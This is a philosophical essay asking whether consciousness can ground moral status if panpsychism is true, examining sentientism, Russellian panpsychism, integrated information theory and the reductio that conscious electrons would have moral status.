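# If consciousness is widespread, can experience still be the basis of moral status?

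## Experience, moral status and how far consciousness might extend

An experience-based account of moral status holds that a being matters morally because it is conscious. On such an account, dogs matter and stones don't, because dogs have experiences. These accounts are old and popular, especially in writing about animals. The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question is whether a creature can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk. Peter Singer, a leading modern philosopher of animal ethics, drew the boundary of moral concern in the same place.

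That explanation works only if neither stones nor their constituents have experiences. Some philosophers, called panpsychists, now deny this. They hold that the most fundamental physical things are phenomenally conscious, so if electrons are fundamental, being an electron feels some very simple way. Critics argue that if experience is nearly everywhere, it can't explain who matters. Judging this criticism requires knowing what role experience is meant to play in moral status and how good the reasons are for thinking that experience is so widespread.

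### Experience and mattering

A being is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be that being. Smelling a rose feels a certain way, and so does jamming a finger in a door, but most people think the door itself feels nothing. "Experience" here means phenomenal consciousness, and an "experiencer" is any being that has it, however simple.

The bar is low. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, counts as consciousness the experience of seeing and hearing, of pleasure and sorrow, and of thinking and acting, but a being needs only one of these, and only a trace of it. An experiencer might have no memory, no beliefs and no idea of itself. What it can't lack is some felt quality. A thermostat registers the temperature of a room and switches the heating on, and that alone doesn't make it an experiencer. (Some writers use "sentience" for mere responsiveness of this sort, which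 has caused a good deal of confusion.)

To have moral status is to matter in moral decisions for one's own sake. Chalmers notes that on the standard view, humans and dogs have moral status and cups don't. Smashing a cup can still be wrong, but the wrong is then done to a person, such as the cup's owner or someone who has to walk barefoot over the pieces. Morozov (2025), in *The Normative Problem for Panpsychism*, gives the example that stepping on a squirrel would be wrong in a way that stepping on an acorn would not. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, call the same notion "moral standing" and compare burning an old newspaper with burning an old friend. They think consciousness probably has something to do with the difference, whatever the full account turns out to be.

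Whether a being matters is a separate question from how much it matters. A welfare subject is a being that can be doing well or badly, and so has a welfare level, which may be zero. A being's degree of moral status is how much a given amount of its welfare counts. Suppose a dog and a woman have toothaches that reduce their welfare by the same amount. If her loss counts for more, she has a higher degree of moral status than the dog. Someone who thinks every unit of welfare counts the same can still usually put the woman first, on the ground that she has a much wider welfare range, meaning that at any one time her welfare can rise much higher or fall much lower than the dog's.

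The usual name for an experience-based account is sentientism. Richard Ryder, the animal-rights campaigner whom Chalmers credits with the word, equated sentience with consciousness and tied both to pain and pleasure. But a being could be conscious without being able to feel pain or pleasure, so philosophers now distinguish several versions. According to broad sentientism, a being has moral status if and only if it can have some phenomenal consciousness, however simple. According to narrow sentientism, a being has moral status if and only if it can have experiences with valence, meaning experiences that feel good or bad. According to motivational sentientism, a being has moral status if and only if it has conscious states that present it with reasons to act. Chalmers has recently replaced "broad" and "narrow" with "consciousness sentientism" and "affective sentientism", because he finds the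 older labels opaque. Roelofs and Kuske (2024) keep the older labels in *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, a survey of what panpsychism would mean for ethics.

An imaginary creature might experience only an unvarying hum, which it neither likes nor dislikes and which never inclines it to do anything. The creature has moral status on broad sentientism, but not on the narrow or motivational versions. Those two versions differ on beings that have reasons without feelings, such as an imaginary scientist who pursues the truth with no pleasure or pain. The definitions include the word "capacity" because a person in dreamless sleep has no experiences, yet nobody thinks she stops mattering while she sleeps.

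### All experiencers, or only experiencers?

The view that a being has moral status if and only if it has experiences combines two claims, and either can be true without the other. *Boundaries of Consideration* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023), a lecture on how ethics should respond to the biology of felt experience, calls them the "all" side and the "only" side. If all experiencers have moral status, then experience is sufficient for it. If only experiencers have moral status, then experience is necessary for it. An environmental ethicist who thinks that trees feel nothing but still have moral status rejects "only" and can accept "all". Someone who thinks that moral status requires both experience and the ability to make plans accepts "only" and rejects "all".

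Panpsychism is a problem for the claim that all experiencers matter morally. If the world contains vastly more experiencers than anyone thought, that claim gives moral status to every one of them. The claim that only experiencers matter would exclude less than before, but it would leave open whether any of the additional experiencers matter.

Some of the best-known thought experiments in the area support the "only" side. Chalmers imagines a runaway trolley that will hit either one conscious human or five philosophical zombies, beings as much like humans as possible but with no experience. Many people would save the human, which suggests that the zombies matter much less than she does, and perhaps not at all. Chalmers then considers a choice between a single conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies. People disagree about this case, and he reports that his own intuitions are unclear.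 If he really faced the choice, he would kill the chicken, partly because he isn't certain enough that zombies don't matter to risk a planet of them. He also thinks it arguable that intelligence, rationality and agency confer some moral status without consciousness.

Chalmers is sympathetic to the view that consciousness is necessary for moral status, but he doesn't think it is obviously correct. He holds without hedging that a capacity for experiences that feel good or bad is enough for moral status, and only tentatively that a capacity for any sort of experience is enough. The zombie cases can't support the tentative claim, because even if everyone agreed about them, they would show only that a thing without experience doesn't matter, which doesn't imply that a thing with very little experience does.

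### Why experience looks like the right basis

In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, Kammerer argues from an imagined case. Piotr has a rare disease that wakes him every night and puts him through an hour of the most excruciating pain imaginable, so intense that he can't move or speak. Then he goes back to sleep. The episodes leave no memory, conscious or unconscious, and they don't change how he is disposed to think or act.

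Almost everyone judges that something terrible happens to Piotr at night. The odd details rule out other explanations for this judgement. He doesn't scream, flinch or dread the evening, he isn't traumatised, and his days go as well as they otherwise would. The remaining explanation is how the hour feels, which seems to be enough to make it bad.

Kammerer admits that the case eliminates only some rival explanations. Piotr's nervous system is still active, and an opponent could claim that the badness lies in the neural activity. Morozov has two answers. People judge pain to be bad even when they know nothing about neurophysiology, and a scientist who compared the brain activity of a person in agony with that of a person in bliss couldn't tell which was which until one of them reported how it felt. Neither answer seems decisive. People knew that water quenches thirst before they knew anything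 about hydrogen, yet it was H₂O that quenched it. The point about brain scans concerns how scientists find out that a brain state is painful, and leaves open what makes the state bad. Still, the opponent's position is strange, because if the same neural activity went on in Piotr without pain, most people would stop worrying about his nights, or at least worry much less.

The more serious limitation is that Piotr is in pain. His case is a very strong argument that agony is bad because of how it feels, but it has no bearing on the creature with the hum. Someone who finds the argument wholly convincing has a reason to think that beings that can suffer matter, but needs a further argument to conclude that everything that has experiences matters.

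People also tie moral concern to experience in ordinary practice. Kammerer observes that anaesthetists work to suppress conscious pain, and that people don't much care whether some unconscious counterpart of pain continues during the operation. What people conclude about whether fish, lobsters or bees feel anything usually changes how much they care about those animals. Even philosophers who start from something else tend to come back to experience. Godfrey-Smith discusses Christine Korsgaard, who builds on Kant and starts from the making of choices, and Martha Nussbaum, who starts from the striving that makes up an animal's life. Neither is a utilitarian, and neither officially bases her theory on experience, yet both restrict their conclusions to sentient animals and use plants as the contrasting case.

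A different line of support starts from interests. Shelly Kagan argued that if preferring one's own species is mere prejudice, then so is preferring conscious things to non-conscious ones. Singer's argument against speciesism rests on the principle that equal interests count equally, whoever has them, and Kagan thinks this principle should also cover the interests of things that aren't conscious. Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, replies that non-conscious things may have no interests.

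On Lee's definition, something is in a being's interest when it increases that being's welfare. An octopus clearly has interests in this sense, as do many other non-humans, but no non-conscious thing *clearly* does. By "clearly" Lee means that nearly everyone accepts it. A few philosophers ascribe interests to plants or corporations, but their claim needs defending. One can check this against the usual lists of what makes a life go well. Pleasure requires consciousness by anybody's standards. This is less obvious for desire, knowledge and friendship, but in each case some philosophers argue that nobody could have that good without being conscious.

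Lee then adds a principle that hardly anyone disputes, that any welfare subject has moral status. Together, the two claims show why experience-based accounts seem so natural. Without consciousness, nothing that happens to a thing is good or bad *for it*, so there is no one on whose behalf to object.

Lee thinks this puts the burden of proof on those who attribute interests to unconscious things, but doesn't show that they are wrong. Lee also thinks that "only conscious things have interests" is too weak to capture what sentientists believe, because it states only a necessary condition, which may have no moral significance. Nearly everyone accepts, Lee writes, that fundamental things such as quarks have no interests. Being non-fundamental is therefore necessary for having interests, yet nobody supposes that it matters morally. Lee proposes that sentientists mean that consciousness is what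 *makes* an entity a welfare subject. The quark example is then awkward for panpsychists, because if this proposal is right and quarks are conscious, quarks are welfare subjects, and nearly everyone is wrong to think they have no interests.

Accounts differ on how consciousness brings moral status with it. *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (2025) distinguishes three explanations: consciousness is valuable to whoever has it, sentience gives a being the capacity for welfare, or sentience gives a being a level of welfare. The article defends the last. The difference matters for very simple beings. The creature with the hum can't do better or worse than it does, so it is hard to credit it with a capacity for welfare. But Lee holds that having a welfare level of zero differs from having no welfare level, just as having an empty bank account differs from having no account. If the creature's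 level is zero, it might have moral status under the welfare-level explanation even though the capacity explanation would exclude it.

### The route to conscious electrons

Consciousness could be fairly widespread without any exotic metaphysics. Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment by Matilda Gibbons and others in Lars Chittka's laboratory, in which bumblebees could feed from heated or unheated feeders. The bees avoided the painfully hot feeders less when these held the sweeter sugar solution, and they relied on memory to make this trade-off. Biologists count such trade-offs as good evidence of felt pain in crustaceans. An electric shock leaves snails generally sensitised for some time, which Godfrey-Smith compares to an anxious mood. He calls the bee evidence less than decisive and warns against extending it to all insects. But he no longer thinks insects mark the limit of where experience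 might be found, and he suspects that fainter forms of it exist in other groups of animals.

Even this modest expansion has met moral objections. Peter Carruthers wrote in 2007 that he took it as a fixed point that invertebrates make no direct claims on anybody, and that he would regard the contrary belief as "a serious moral perversion". He would count it against an ethical theory if it implied otherwise. The same kind of objection would be much stronger against a theory that implied electrons make such claims.

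Russellian panpsychism, named after Bertrand Russell, is the view that experience is the intrinsic nature of the things whose relations physics describes. Its argument that electrons have experience doesn't rely on biology. Gottlieb and Fischer consider this view arguably the most popular form of panpsychism.

Physics describes an electron by how it affects other things and how they affect it. Its mass means that it resists acceleration and attracts other things with mass. Its negative charge means that it repels other electrons and attracts protons. Physics describes protons in the same way. Even a complete physics would describe only what mass and charge do, not what they are.

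The Russellian next claims that a world can't be made up of relations alone. There must be things that stand in the relations, and those things must have some nature of their own. Similarly, the rules of chess fix how a bishop moves, and you could learn them all without finding out what the bishop on the table is made of, but it has to be made of something. Philosophers call the properties that occupy the roles "quiddities".

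No experiment can show what the quiddities, or intrinsic natures, of things are like, because experiments only reveal what things do. But people seem to be directly acquainted with one intrinsic nature. A man with a headache knows what it is like, as well as what brought it on and what it makes him do. Experience is thus the only intrinsic nature anyone knows. If all matter has an intrinsic nature, the simplest guess is that it is all of this same general kind. What physicists call the electron's charge would then be, in itself, a very basic form of experience.

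Whatever has an experience is a subject of experience, so if electrons have experiences, they are experiencers. Gottlieb and Fischer emphasise that, given panpsychism, this is true by definition. They add that the "micro" in the panpsychist term "micro-experience" refers to the kind of thing that has the experience. Micro-experience may be utterly unlike human experience, but it is no less an experience. There is something it is like to be an electron, in the same sense that there is something it is like to be a human. Whether an electron's experience is ever pleasant or unpleasant is a separate question, and philosophers call this valence, if it exists, micro-valence.

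Russellian panpsychism appeals to people mainly because it promises to keep what is right in both physicalism and dualism. Physicalists argue that physical events have physical causes, so a mind separate from the physical world would have no physical effects. Dualists argue that we can conceive of a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person with no experience, and that the facts about experience therefore can't be deduced from the physical facts. Russellian panpsychists accept much of both arguments. They hold that experience can't be deduced from the roles that physicists describe, but that it still has physical effects because it is what plays those roles.

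Morozov adds that nobody has explained how feeling would emerge from interactions among things that feel nothing. By contrast, we can explain how water is liquid, although no single molecule is, by how the molecules interact. If experience existed at the most basic level from the start, evolution didn't have to produce it.

The argument can be challenged at several points. Some philosophers think that relations might be all there is, and that the demand for something underneath them is left over from thinking about chess pieces. The argument also generalizes weakly from a single sample, since the only intrinsic natures anybody claims to know are those of a few brain processes, which are hardly typical of matter. Panpsychists can reply that the alternative is to postulate a second kind of intrinsic nature that nobody is acquainted with, which is less economical. That is a reasonable reply,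 but economy isn't usually enough to justify confidence that electrons have experiences.

Panprotopsychism, a close rival, accepts most of the argument but avoids its conclusion. It holds that fundamental things have special properties that aren't themselves experiences but together constitute experience when they occur in the right structure. On this view, there is nothing it is like to be an electron. Panpsychists also have to explain how many small experiencers could combine into one large one, and no explanation has yet won general acceptance. Russellian panpsychism is therefore well short of established, but it has able defenders and is a serious contender. That is enough for a conflict with experience-based ethics, because a theory of who matters is in an uncomfortable position if a serious metaphysical hypothesis, were it correct, would make its results absurd.

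### Rocks, plants, cells and dogs

If every electron is conscious, it doesn't follow that a rock is, just as a thousand people can each have a headache without the crowd having one of its own. Roelofs and Kuske report that panpsychists agree that fundamental things and human beings are conscious, but disagree widely about what lies in between.

Universalism, at one extreme, is the view that every physical object and every collection of objects is conscious. On this view, a rock is conscious, and so is the collection made up of the rock and the nearest dog. Roelofs has defended universalism. The main reason for it is that nobody has found a sharp, non-arbitrary line between systems unified enough to be conscious and those that aren't. If no line is defensible, universalists conclude, we shouldn't draw one. Roelofs would allow an exception for collections so scattered that their parts don't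 interact physically at all, but gravity reaches nearly everywhere, so the exception makes no practical difference.

Other philosophers draw the line at life. On biopsychism, consciousness exists in living things and nowhere else. Biopsychist panpsychism is a hybrid: fundamental things are conscious anyway, and living organisms are the only larger things that are. Freya Mathews defends a version of it on the ground that an organism creates and maintains a self, for which things can go well or badly. A heat-seeking missile steers towards heat, but on her view it doesn't matter to the missile whether it gets there. (She also counts the cosmos as a self, so hers isn't a pure case.)

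A third approach draws on integrated information theory, a scientific theory of consciousness. Integrated information is, roughly, a measure of how much the state of a whole system fixes about its past and future beyond what its parts fix separately. According to the theory, a system is conscious if it is a local maximum, meaning that it has more integrated information than any larger or smaller system that overlaps with it. Even a very simple system can be conscious on this view, so long as it isn't part of something more integrated. It can also lose its consciousness by becoming part of a more integrated system, so a water molecule may be conscious while it drifts through the air and stop being conscious when it becomes part of somebody's brain.

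This last feature is why the theory as it stands isn't panpsychism, since panpsychists think that matter is conscious wherever it is. Some panpsychists have adapted the theory by assuming that fundamental things are conscious and using maxima of integrated information only to explain when small consciousnesses combine into a bigger one.

The table compares these views. "Probably" marks answers that depend on measurements nobody has made.

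| View | Electron | Rock | Plant | Plant cell | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biopsychism | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it counts as an organism | Yes |
| Biopsychist panpsychism | Yes | No, only its particles | Yes | Yes, if it counts as an organism | Yes |
| Integrated information theory | At most when outside a more integrated system | Probably not as a whole | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
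| Panpsychism with integrated information | Yes | Probably not as a whole | Probably not | Probably | Yes |

Everyone agrees about the dog. The plant is more interesting, because the views disagree about *where* in it the experience is.

For the biopsychist, something is a subject if it organises and maintains itself. An oak does this as a whole. It grows towards the light and closes over its wounds, and we can sensibly call the entire tree healthy or diseased. The biopsychist therefore counts the tree as a subject. A single cell of the oak also maintains itself, in a way, so the entry for the cell depends on whether a living part of an organism is an organism in its own right.

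According to integrated information theory, when systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. Roelofs and Kuske think that an individual plant cell is likely to be more integrated than the plant it belongs to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each cell in an oak scores 10 and the whole oak scores 2. Each cell is then conscious, and the oak is not, because it overlaps with cells that score higher. In a dog, if a single neuron scores 10 and the working brain scores 1,000, the brain is conscious rather than its neurons, so the dog has one mind. Hedda Hassel Mørch, a philosopher who has worked on combining the theory with panpsychism, concludes that in terms of consciousness a plant would be "a society, not an individual".

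Mørch's picture has some support even apart from the theory. As Roelofs and Kuske point out, plants have no fixed body plan. A gardener can graft a branch from one tree onto another, and as far as anyone can tell its leaves carry on exactly as before. An animal's brain collects signals from the whole body and distinguishes the body from its surroundings, but nothing in a tree seems to do that. A biopsychist can reply that this shows only that trees are loosely organised selves, which may still have some dim experience of their own. If the biopsychist is right, someone who fells an oak destroys one large experiencer, whereas on Mørch's picture they destroy a great many tiny ones and the tree as a whole has no experience.

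Panpsychists needn't be as liberal as any of the views in the table. Roelofs and Kuske note that a panpsychist could hold that fundamental things are conscious but that, among larger things, only those with a particular kind of brain architecture or a capacity for flexible learning are. Few panpsychists do, and Roelofs and Kuske plausibly explain why. Someone who thinks consciousness has to arise from matter that lacks it will look for a system special enough to produce it, and nervous systems are the obvious candidates. A panpsychist thinks the consciousness is already there and looks only for systems unified enough to count as one thing, which are far more common.

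According to broad sentientism, everything marked "yes" in the table has moral status. Combined with universalism, the view implies that everything has moral status, including the pebble and the collection of all pebbles. Combined with a more restrictive panpsychism, it excludes the pebble but includes every particle in it. Both results are forms of universal moral status, the claim that everything, or every fundamental thing, matters morally for its own sake. Some authors call this claim panmoralism.

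## The argument from widespread consciousness, premise by premise

Hardly anyone thinks that electrons matter morally for their own sake. If panpsychism and broad sentientism together imply that they do, an obvious reaction is that the two views can't both be true. Critics also object that if acorns are conscious as well as squirrels, consciousness can't explain why stepping on a squirrel is worse than stepping on an acorn. These two arguments rest on different premises, so a panpsychist could answer one without answering the other.

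### The reductio

A reductio derives something unacceptable from a set of assumptions, in order to show that at least one of the assumptions is false. This one is short:

1. Electrons are conscious.
2. Whatever is conscious has moral status.
3. So electrons have moral status.
4. But electrons don't have moral status.
5. So either electrons aren't conscious, or some conscious things have no moral status.

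The argument is valid, so anybody who accepts both panpsychism and the claim that consciousness is enough for moral status has to accept that electrons matter morally. Rejecting that conclusion means giving up at least one of the two claims, but the argument doesn't establish which.

Steinebrunner (2024), in a conference abstract titled *The Ethical Implications of Radical Metaphysics of Consciousness*, takes panpsychism as given and asks what happens to sentientism, which he defines as the view that conscious experience is at least sufficient for moral status. If both are true, everything has moral status, and he thinks a panpsychist can't accept that. So the panpsychist has to explain why electrons, although conscious, lack whatever moral status requires. Steinebrunner thinks panpsychists can hardly justify such an explanation, given their "liberal naturalism", roughly a view of nature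 that includes experience as a basic feature that physics leaves out. One possible reason is that panpsychists deny that consciousness could arise from matter that has none, so it would be awkward for them to say that morally important consciousness arises from consciousness with no moral importance.

Steinebrunner concludes that if panpsychism is true, sentientism is false, though he leaves open which of these views the reductio ultimately counts against. He also concludes that panpsychists should join illusionists, who deny that phenomenal consciousness exists, in rejecting its moral significance. This second conclusion goes too far, because the reductio, if it works, refutes only the claim that consciousness is *enough* for moral status. Consciousness could still be part of what gives a being moral status.

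The reductio does not refute the claim that only conscious things matter. But that claim may not help much, because it excludes nothing if universalism is true. A panpsychist who relies on it needs some further property to determine which conscious things matter.

### The squirrel and the acorn

Morozov, writing in Russian, builds his argument on the squirrel and the acorn, and the judgement about them is much harder to doubt than anything about electrons. He defines panpsychism as the view that everything is conscious in some form, which includes the acorn. His problem can be put like this:

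1. Stepping on a squirrel is wrong in a way that stepping on an acorn isn't.
2. A good account of moral status explains this difference.
3. The experience-based explanation is that squirrels are conscious and acorns aren't.
4. If panpsychism is true, acorns are conscious too.
5. So if panpsychism is true, the experience-based account can't explain the difference.

Unlike the reductio, this argument doesn't assume that acorns or electrons have no moral status, so someone willing to accept that electrons matter a little can still find it persuasive.

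Morozov presents the problem as a failure of reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's name for the state in which our theories and considered judgements fit together. He thinks there are good reasons for panpsychism in the philosophy of mind and for sentientism in ethics, and that the trouble starts only when someone holds both. If everything is conscious and everything conscious has moral status, then nothing lacks moral status, and he thinks this seems to undermine the idea of moral status itself. He considers four replies: that only pleasant, unpleasant or motivating experiences count, that fundamental things have only the ingredients of consciousness, that an experience's value comes from how its subject evaluates it rather than how it feels, and that we should revise our ethics to include the new beings. None fully satisfies him, but he calls the problem a serious obstacle for panpsychism,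 not a decisive objection.

The weakest premise is that acorns are conscious if panpsychism is true. Universalists will agree, and so may biopsychist panpsychists, but more restrictive panpsychists can say that an acorn contains an enormous number of experiencers without being one. A squirrel also contains an enormous number of experiencers, but in addition there is something it is like to be the squirrel. The original explanation then stands as it was, because the squirrel is conscious and the acorn isn't. (These panpsychists still have the reductio to deal with, since they have to say something about the acorn's electrons.)

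Even if the acorn is conscious, experience could still explain the moral difference between it and the squirrel, because their experiences are presumably very different. A squirrel under a boot is in agony. Being under a boot, if it feels like anything to an acorn, may feel no worse than being anywhere else. An experience-based account can appeal to this difference, as long as it doesn't treat being conscious as the only thing about experience that matters.

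Even in that reply, there was no need to concede that a property everything has can't be what makes anything matter. Suppose Anna and Ben both have lottery tickets, and only Anna wins. Having a ticket can't explain why Anna won and Ben didn't, but it is part of why Anna won, since she couldn't have won without one. Similarly, why the squirrel matters and why it matters more than the acorn are different questions. A property that both the squirrel and the acorn have could help answer the first question even if it is useless for the second.

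Piotr wakes every night to an hour of agony that he never remembers. If somebody proved halfway through the hour that pebbles are conscious, his pain would be no less bad, because its badness depends on how the hour feels, not on whether pebbles are conscious. So experience could still ground value even if everything had it.

Experience would, however, stop being useful as a boundary for moral status, and that is a real loss. If universalism were true, asking whether lobsters feel anything would no longer help us decide whether to worry about them, because plants and lamp posts would feel something too.

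A similar dispute concerns whether the word "conscious" would still mean anything if everything were conscious. Roelofs and Buchanan (2018), in *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being*, discuss the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who holds that the word gets its meaning from clear examples. On his view, a definition that counts DVD players as conscious is a bad definition, just as an account of heat would be bad if it made boiling water colder than ice. Roelofs and Buchanan agree that some words work this way. If someone announced that electrons, light and space were all cats, we would suspect that the word "cat" had lost its meaning. But they think phenomenal consciousness is different, because each of us can pick it out from our own case, as having states like *this*, without comparing ourselves with something unconscious. Much the same seems true of mattering, since a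 man with toothache can understand what it is for his pain to matter before he has found anything that doesn't.

### A galaxy full of aliens

Perhaps the panpsychist's result is a problem because it gives moral status to too many things. We can test this by imagining that the universe contains many more conscious beings, none of them simple.

Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, argue that some extraterrestrials are likely to be conscious. They cite a survey that found median scientific estimates of more than one technological civilisation per galaxy at some point in the galaxy's lifetime. For their own argument, they assume only a thousand civilisations among the roughly one trillion galaxies in the observable universe, or one per billion galaxies. These aliens would probably have a rather different chemistry from ours,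 but they would seek complex goals, communicate and cooperate. Pober and Schwitzgebel think it would be unreasonable to suppose that only the species built like us are conscious.

The more generous estimate is a trillion civilisations. If each has ten billion conscious members, there are 10²² conscious aliens, or about a trillion for every human now alive. If astronomers discovered them, we would learn that far more beings matter than anyone had thought. It's hard to imagine anyone taking the discovery to refute the view that conscious beings matter.

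This might be so easy to accept because the aliens are far away. So suppose that many of them arrive on Earth, hungry and homeless. Their arrival could be a catastrophe for us, and we might be able to help only a few, but neither fact would show that they don't matter. Electrons are more numerous still (a gram of water contains about 3 × 10²³ of them, some thirty times the number of aliens), but if we added aliens until the numbers matched, the aliens would still matter.

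The aliens leave plenty of matter unconscious, so maybe we are bothered by the idea of consciousness being everywhere. Suppose, then, that every pebble has a mental life as rich as a person's, including hopes, grudges and toothaches. This is much harder to believe than the story about aliens. But someone who came to believe it would still think that toothaches matter, and would be horrified that people drive over gravel.

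The remaining difficulty is that electrons are so simple. An electron presumably has no plans or memories, and there may be nothing it likes or dislikes. If this is why its moral status is hard to accept, then a single imaginary creature that experiences only an unvarying hum raises the same difficulty. If that creature wouldn't matter, then consciousness isn't enough for moral status, whether or not electrons are conscious. If it would matter, it's not clear why the existence of 10²³ such creatures in a gram of water should refute the claim that consciousness is enough.

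Panpsychism is therefore less important to the argument than it first seems. Broad sentientism is supposed to tell us what moral status depends on, so it ought to give the right answer about possible beings as well as actual ones, and even an imaginary counterexample counts against it. Panpsychism turns the imaginary counterexample into an actual one, which makes the problem harder to ignore and raises new questions about how many such beings there are and what we ought to do.

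### Is it absurd that electrons matter?

The reductio also depends on the premise that electrons have no moral status. Nearly everyone would agree, but most would do so because they think that electrons feel nothing. The reductio starts from the assumption that electrons do feel something, so we can't simply carry over our ordinary confidence that they don't matter.

Roelofs and Buchanan examine where this confidence comes from. They use the term "Great Chain of Being" intuition for people's fairly stable ranking of how likely things are to be conscious. Waking adult humans are at the top, followed by birds, mammals and babies, then doubtful cases such as fish and flies, then trees and bacteria, and finally rocks and raindrops. People draw the line between conscious and non-conscious things in different places but mostly agree on the order, so it would be surprising to meet someone who thought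 that plants were conscious and fish weren't. Panpsychism conflicts with this ranking because it implies that at least some things at the very bottom are conscious.

Roelofs and Buchanan think a panpsychist shouldn't dismiss the ranking as a quirk of human psychology, even though common sense has been wrong before, as when people believed that the sun went round the earth. When a friend falls over, bleeds and cries, you can tell that she is in pain, and you use the same capacity to judge that a rock feels nothing. If that capacity is worthless, you lose your reason to think that your friend is in pain.

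Their solution is that the capacity is good at detecting something narrower than consciousness. We can recognise fear, pain or wanting in others because we have had such experiences ourselves. We have no separate sense for consciousness, so we judge that a thing is conscious by detecting some particular experience in it. A being whose experiences were all completely unlike ours would therefore seem to us to have none. So our intuitions that something is conscious are generally reliable, but our intuitions that something isn't conscious are generally unreliable.

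This account is plausible, and it means that people's disbelief in conscious electrons is poor evidence against them. But Roelofs and Buchanan also use it to defend ordinary moral judgements. The experiences that matter in moral theories, such as pleasure, pain and desire, are ones we know from our own lives. If a being had them, we should be able to find out with enough effort. So our intuitions can be a decent guide to which beings matter morally, even though they are a bad guide to which are conscious, and a vegan who accepts panpsychism can still eat plants.

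If this is right, the critic has what the reductio requires, a reason to think electrons don't matter that would still hold if we discovered they were conscious. But failing to detect pain is good evidence that there is none only where we would expect to detect it, so this reason works better for lentils than for electrons. Botanists can study how a plant responds to damage and compare this with what animals do. An electron repels other electrons and attracts protons, and nobody has any idea what it would do differently if it were in pain. Even Piotr, who is human, gives no outward sign of his agony.

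Roelofs and Buchanan admit that they can't rule out alien experiences that matter as much as pain does. They reply that nobody can rule out the possibility that only the number of salt crystals in existence ultimately matters, and that it is reasonable to ignore possibilities we can do nothing sensible about. That seems like good advice, but it gives us a reason not to act on the possibility that electrons matter, which is weaker than a reason to believe that they don't.

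A more careful critic will set aside what people ordinarily think of electrons and suppose that an electron does have some faint experience, which is neither pleasant nor unpleasant and never inclines it to do anything. Would that electron matter for its own sake? Many people will still say no. This judgement doesn't depend on thinking that electrons feel nothing, so it's the best support the premise has. But it is much less secure than the judgement that stones don't matter, and Chalmers tentatively leans the other way.

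The idea that everything has moral status seems absurd partly because of what it would seem to require of us. Roelofs and Buchanan note that someone who won't eat conscious beings would apparently have to give up plants, water and air as well as meat. Morozov recalls the Manichaeans, followers of an ancient religion, who believed that all of nature had a soul and that walking on the ground or working in a field was sinful because it caused nature pain.

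But a being's moral status doesn't rule out harming it. Roelofs and Buchanan suggest that plants, rocks and rivers might all count for something, but that an animal's need to sustain its richer life usually counts for more. They also mention that universalists could take a stranger view. If ashes and rubble are conscious, then nothing we do ever ends consciousness. We only change its form, which is perhaps morally neutral unless pleasures, desires or the like are involved. On this view, even an animal's death isn't bad simply because it ends a consciousness. Roelofs and Buchanan leave readers to decide whether to welcome this conclusion.

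Some panpsychists welcome the conclusion and see it as extending moral concern further, as we have already done with animals. They often connect it with protecting the environment. Morozov thinks this makes the conclusion look more attractive than it is. We worry about pollution and climate change mostly because they harm people and animals. To show that lifeless things matter for their own sake, a panpsychist would have to explain why we should protect an environment in which nothing lived, and our concern for forests and oceans doesn't explain that.

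Gottlieb and Fischer think that panpsychists can accept the result, and compare them to the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis defended modal realism, the view that every possible world is as real as the actual one, so talking donkeys exist in some of them. Many colleagues responded with what he called an incredulous stare. Lewis admitted that his theory conflicted with common sense, but he thought that its benefits outweighed this conflict and that people exaggerated it, since he agreed with everybody else that there are no talking donkeys in *this* world.

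Gottlieb and Fischer think modal realism would conflict with common sense much more severely if it changed how we ought to act. Mark Heller has argued that it does, because it would permit you to let a child drown whom you could have saved. (Very roughly, if you save this child, a child just like her drowns in some other world, so the total number of drownings stays the same.) Gottlieb and Fischer think panpsychism has no such consequence, because we have no idea what is good or bad for electrons. Even if electrons matter, we have no reason to treat them differently. So on their view, panpsychism does conflict with common sense, but not severely.

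The comparison is helpful, but panpsychism poses a greater practical problem than Lewis's view. We can't do anything to a donkey in another possible world, whereas everything we do moves electrons. If electrons have any moral claims on us, only our ignorance shields us from them, and ignorance is less dependable than being unable to affect something. Still, "absurd" seems too strong for the conclusion that electrons have moral status. It would be absurd to treat an electron like a squirrel, but broad sentientism implies only that electrons matter, not how much.

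### Giving up panpsychism instead

Someone who finds the conclusion unacceptable can keep the claim that consciousness is enough for moral status and deny that electrons are conscious. Roelofs and Buchanan observe that most people aren't panpsychists anyway, so rejecting panpsychism could be called the most popular response to its clash with intuition.

Whether it is the right one depends partly on how confident you were to begin with. Suppose a philosopher is 70% confident that whatever is conscious has moral status, and 50% confident that electrons are conscious. These figures add up to 120%, so she has to give a probability of at least 20% to both claims being true together, and therefore at least 20% to electrons having moral status. In general:

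P(electrons have moral status) ≥ P(whatever is conscious has moral status) + P(electrons are conscious) − 1

If someone is certain that electrons don't matter morally, her confidence that electrons are conscious and her confidence that everything conscious has moral status can't add up to more than 100%. If she stays 70% confident in the moral claim, she can give conscious electrons no more than 30%. Someone who gave conscious electrons only 10% from the start can keep any confidence in the moral claim up to 90%. So the reductio isn't much of a problem for most people, only for those who find panpsychism quite likely.

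If we knew that electrons don't matter morally and that everything conscious does, we could infer that electrons aren't conscious. A slave owner who reasoned that slaves can't feel much pain, because otherwise slavery would be monstrous, was using the same form of argument. His reasoning was bad because he had no right to assume that slavery was acceptable. The critic of panpsychism has a milder version of this problem, because the usual reason for thinking that electrons don't matter is that they feel nothing. Anyone who relies on that reason would be arguing in a circle if they then used the moral premise to prove that electrons feel nothing.

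A panpsychist who accepts the reductio might turn to panprotopsychism, the view that fundamental things have only the ingredients of consciousness. Morozov considers a version called panqualityism, which holds that the qualities we experience, such as the sharpness of a pain, exist at the fundamental level without anyone experiencing them. That level then has no subjects who could have moral status. But panqualityism has to explain how subjects arise from things that aren't subjects, and Morozov thinks this only moves the mystery that panpsychism was meant to remove. If so, panqualityism avoids the moral problem but gives up one of the main reasons for accepting panpsychism or anything like it.

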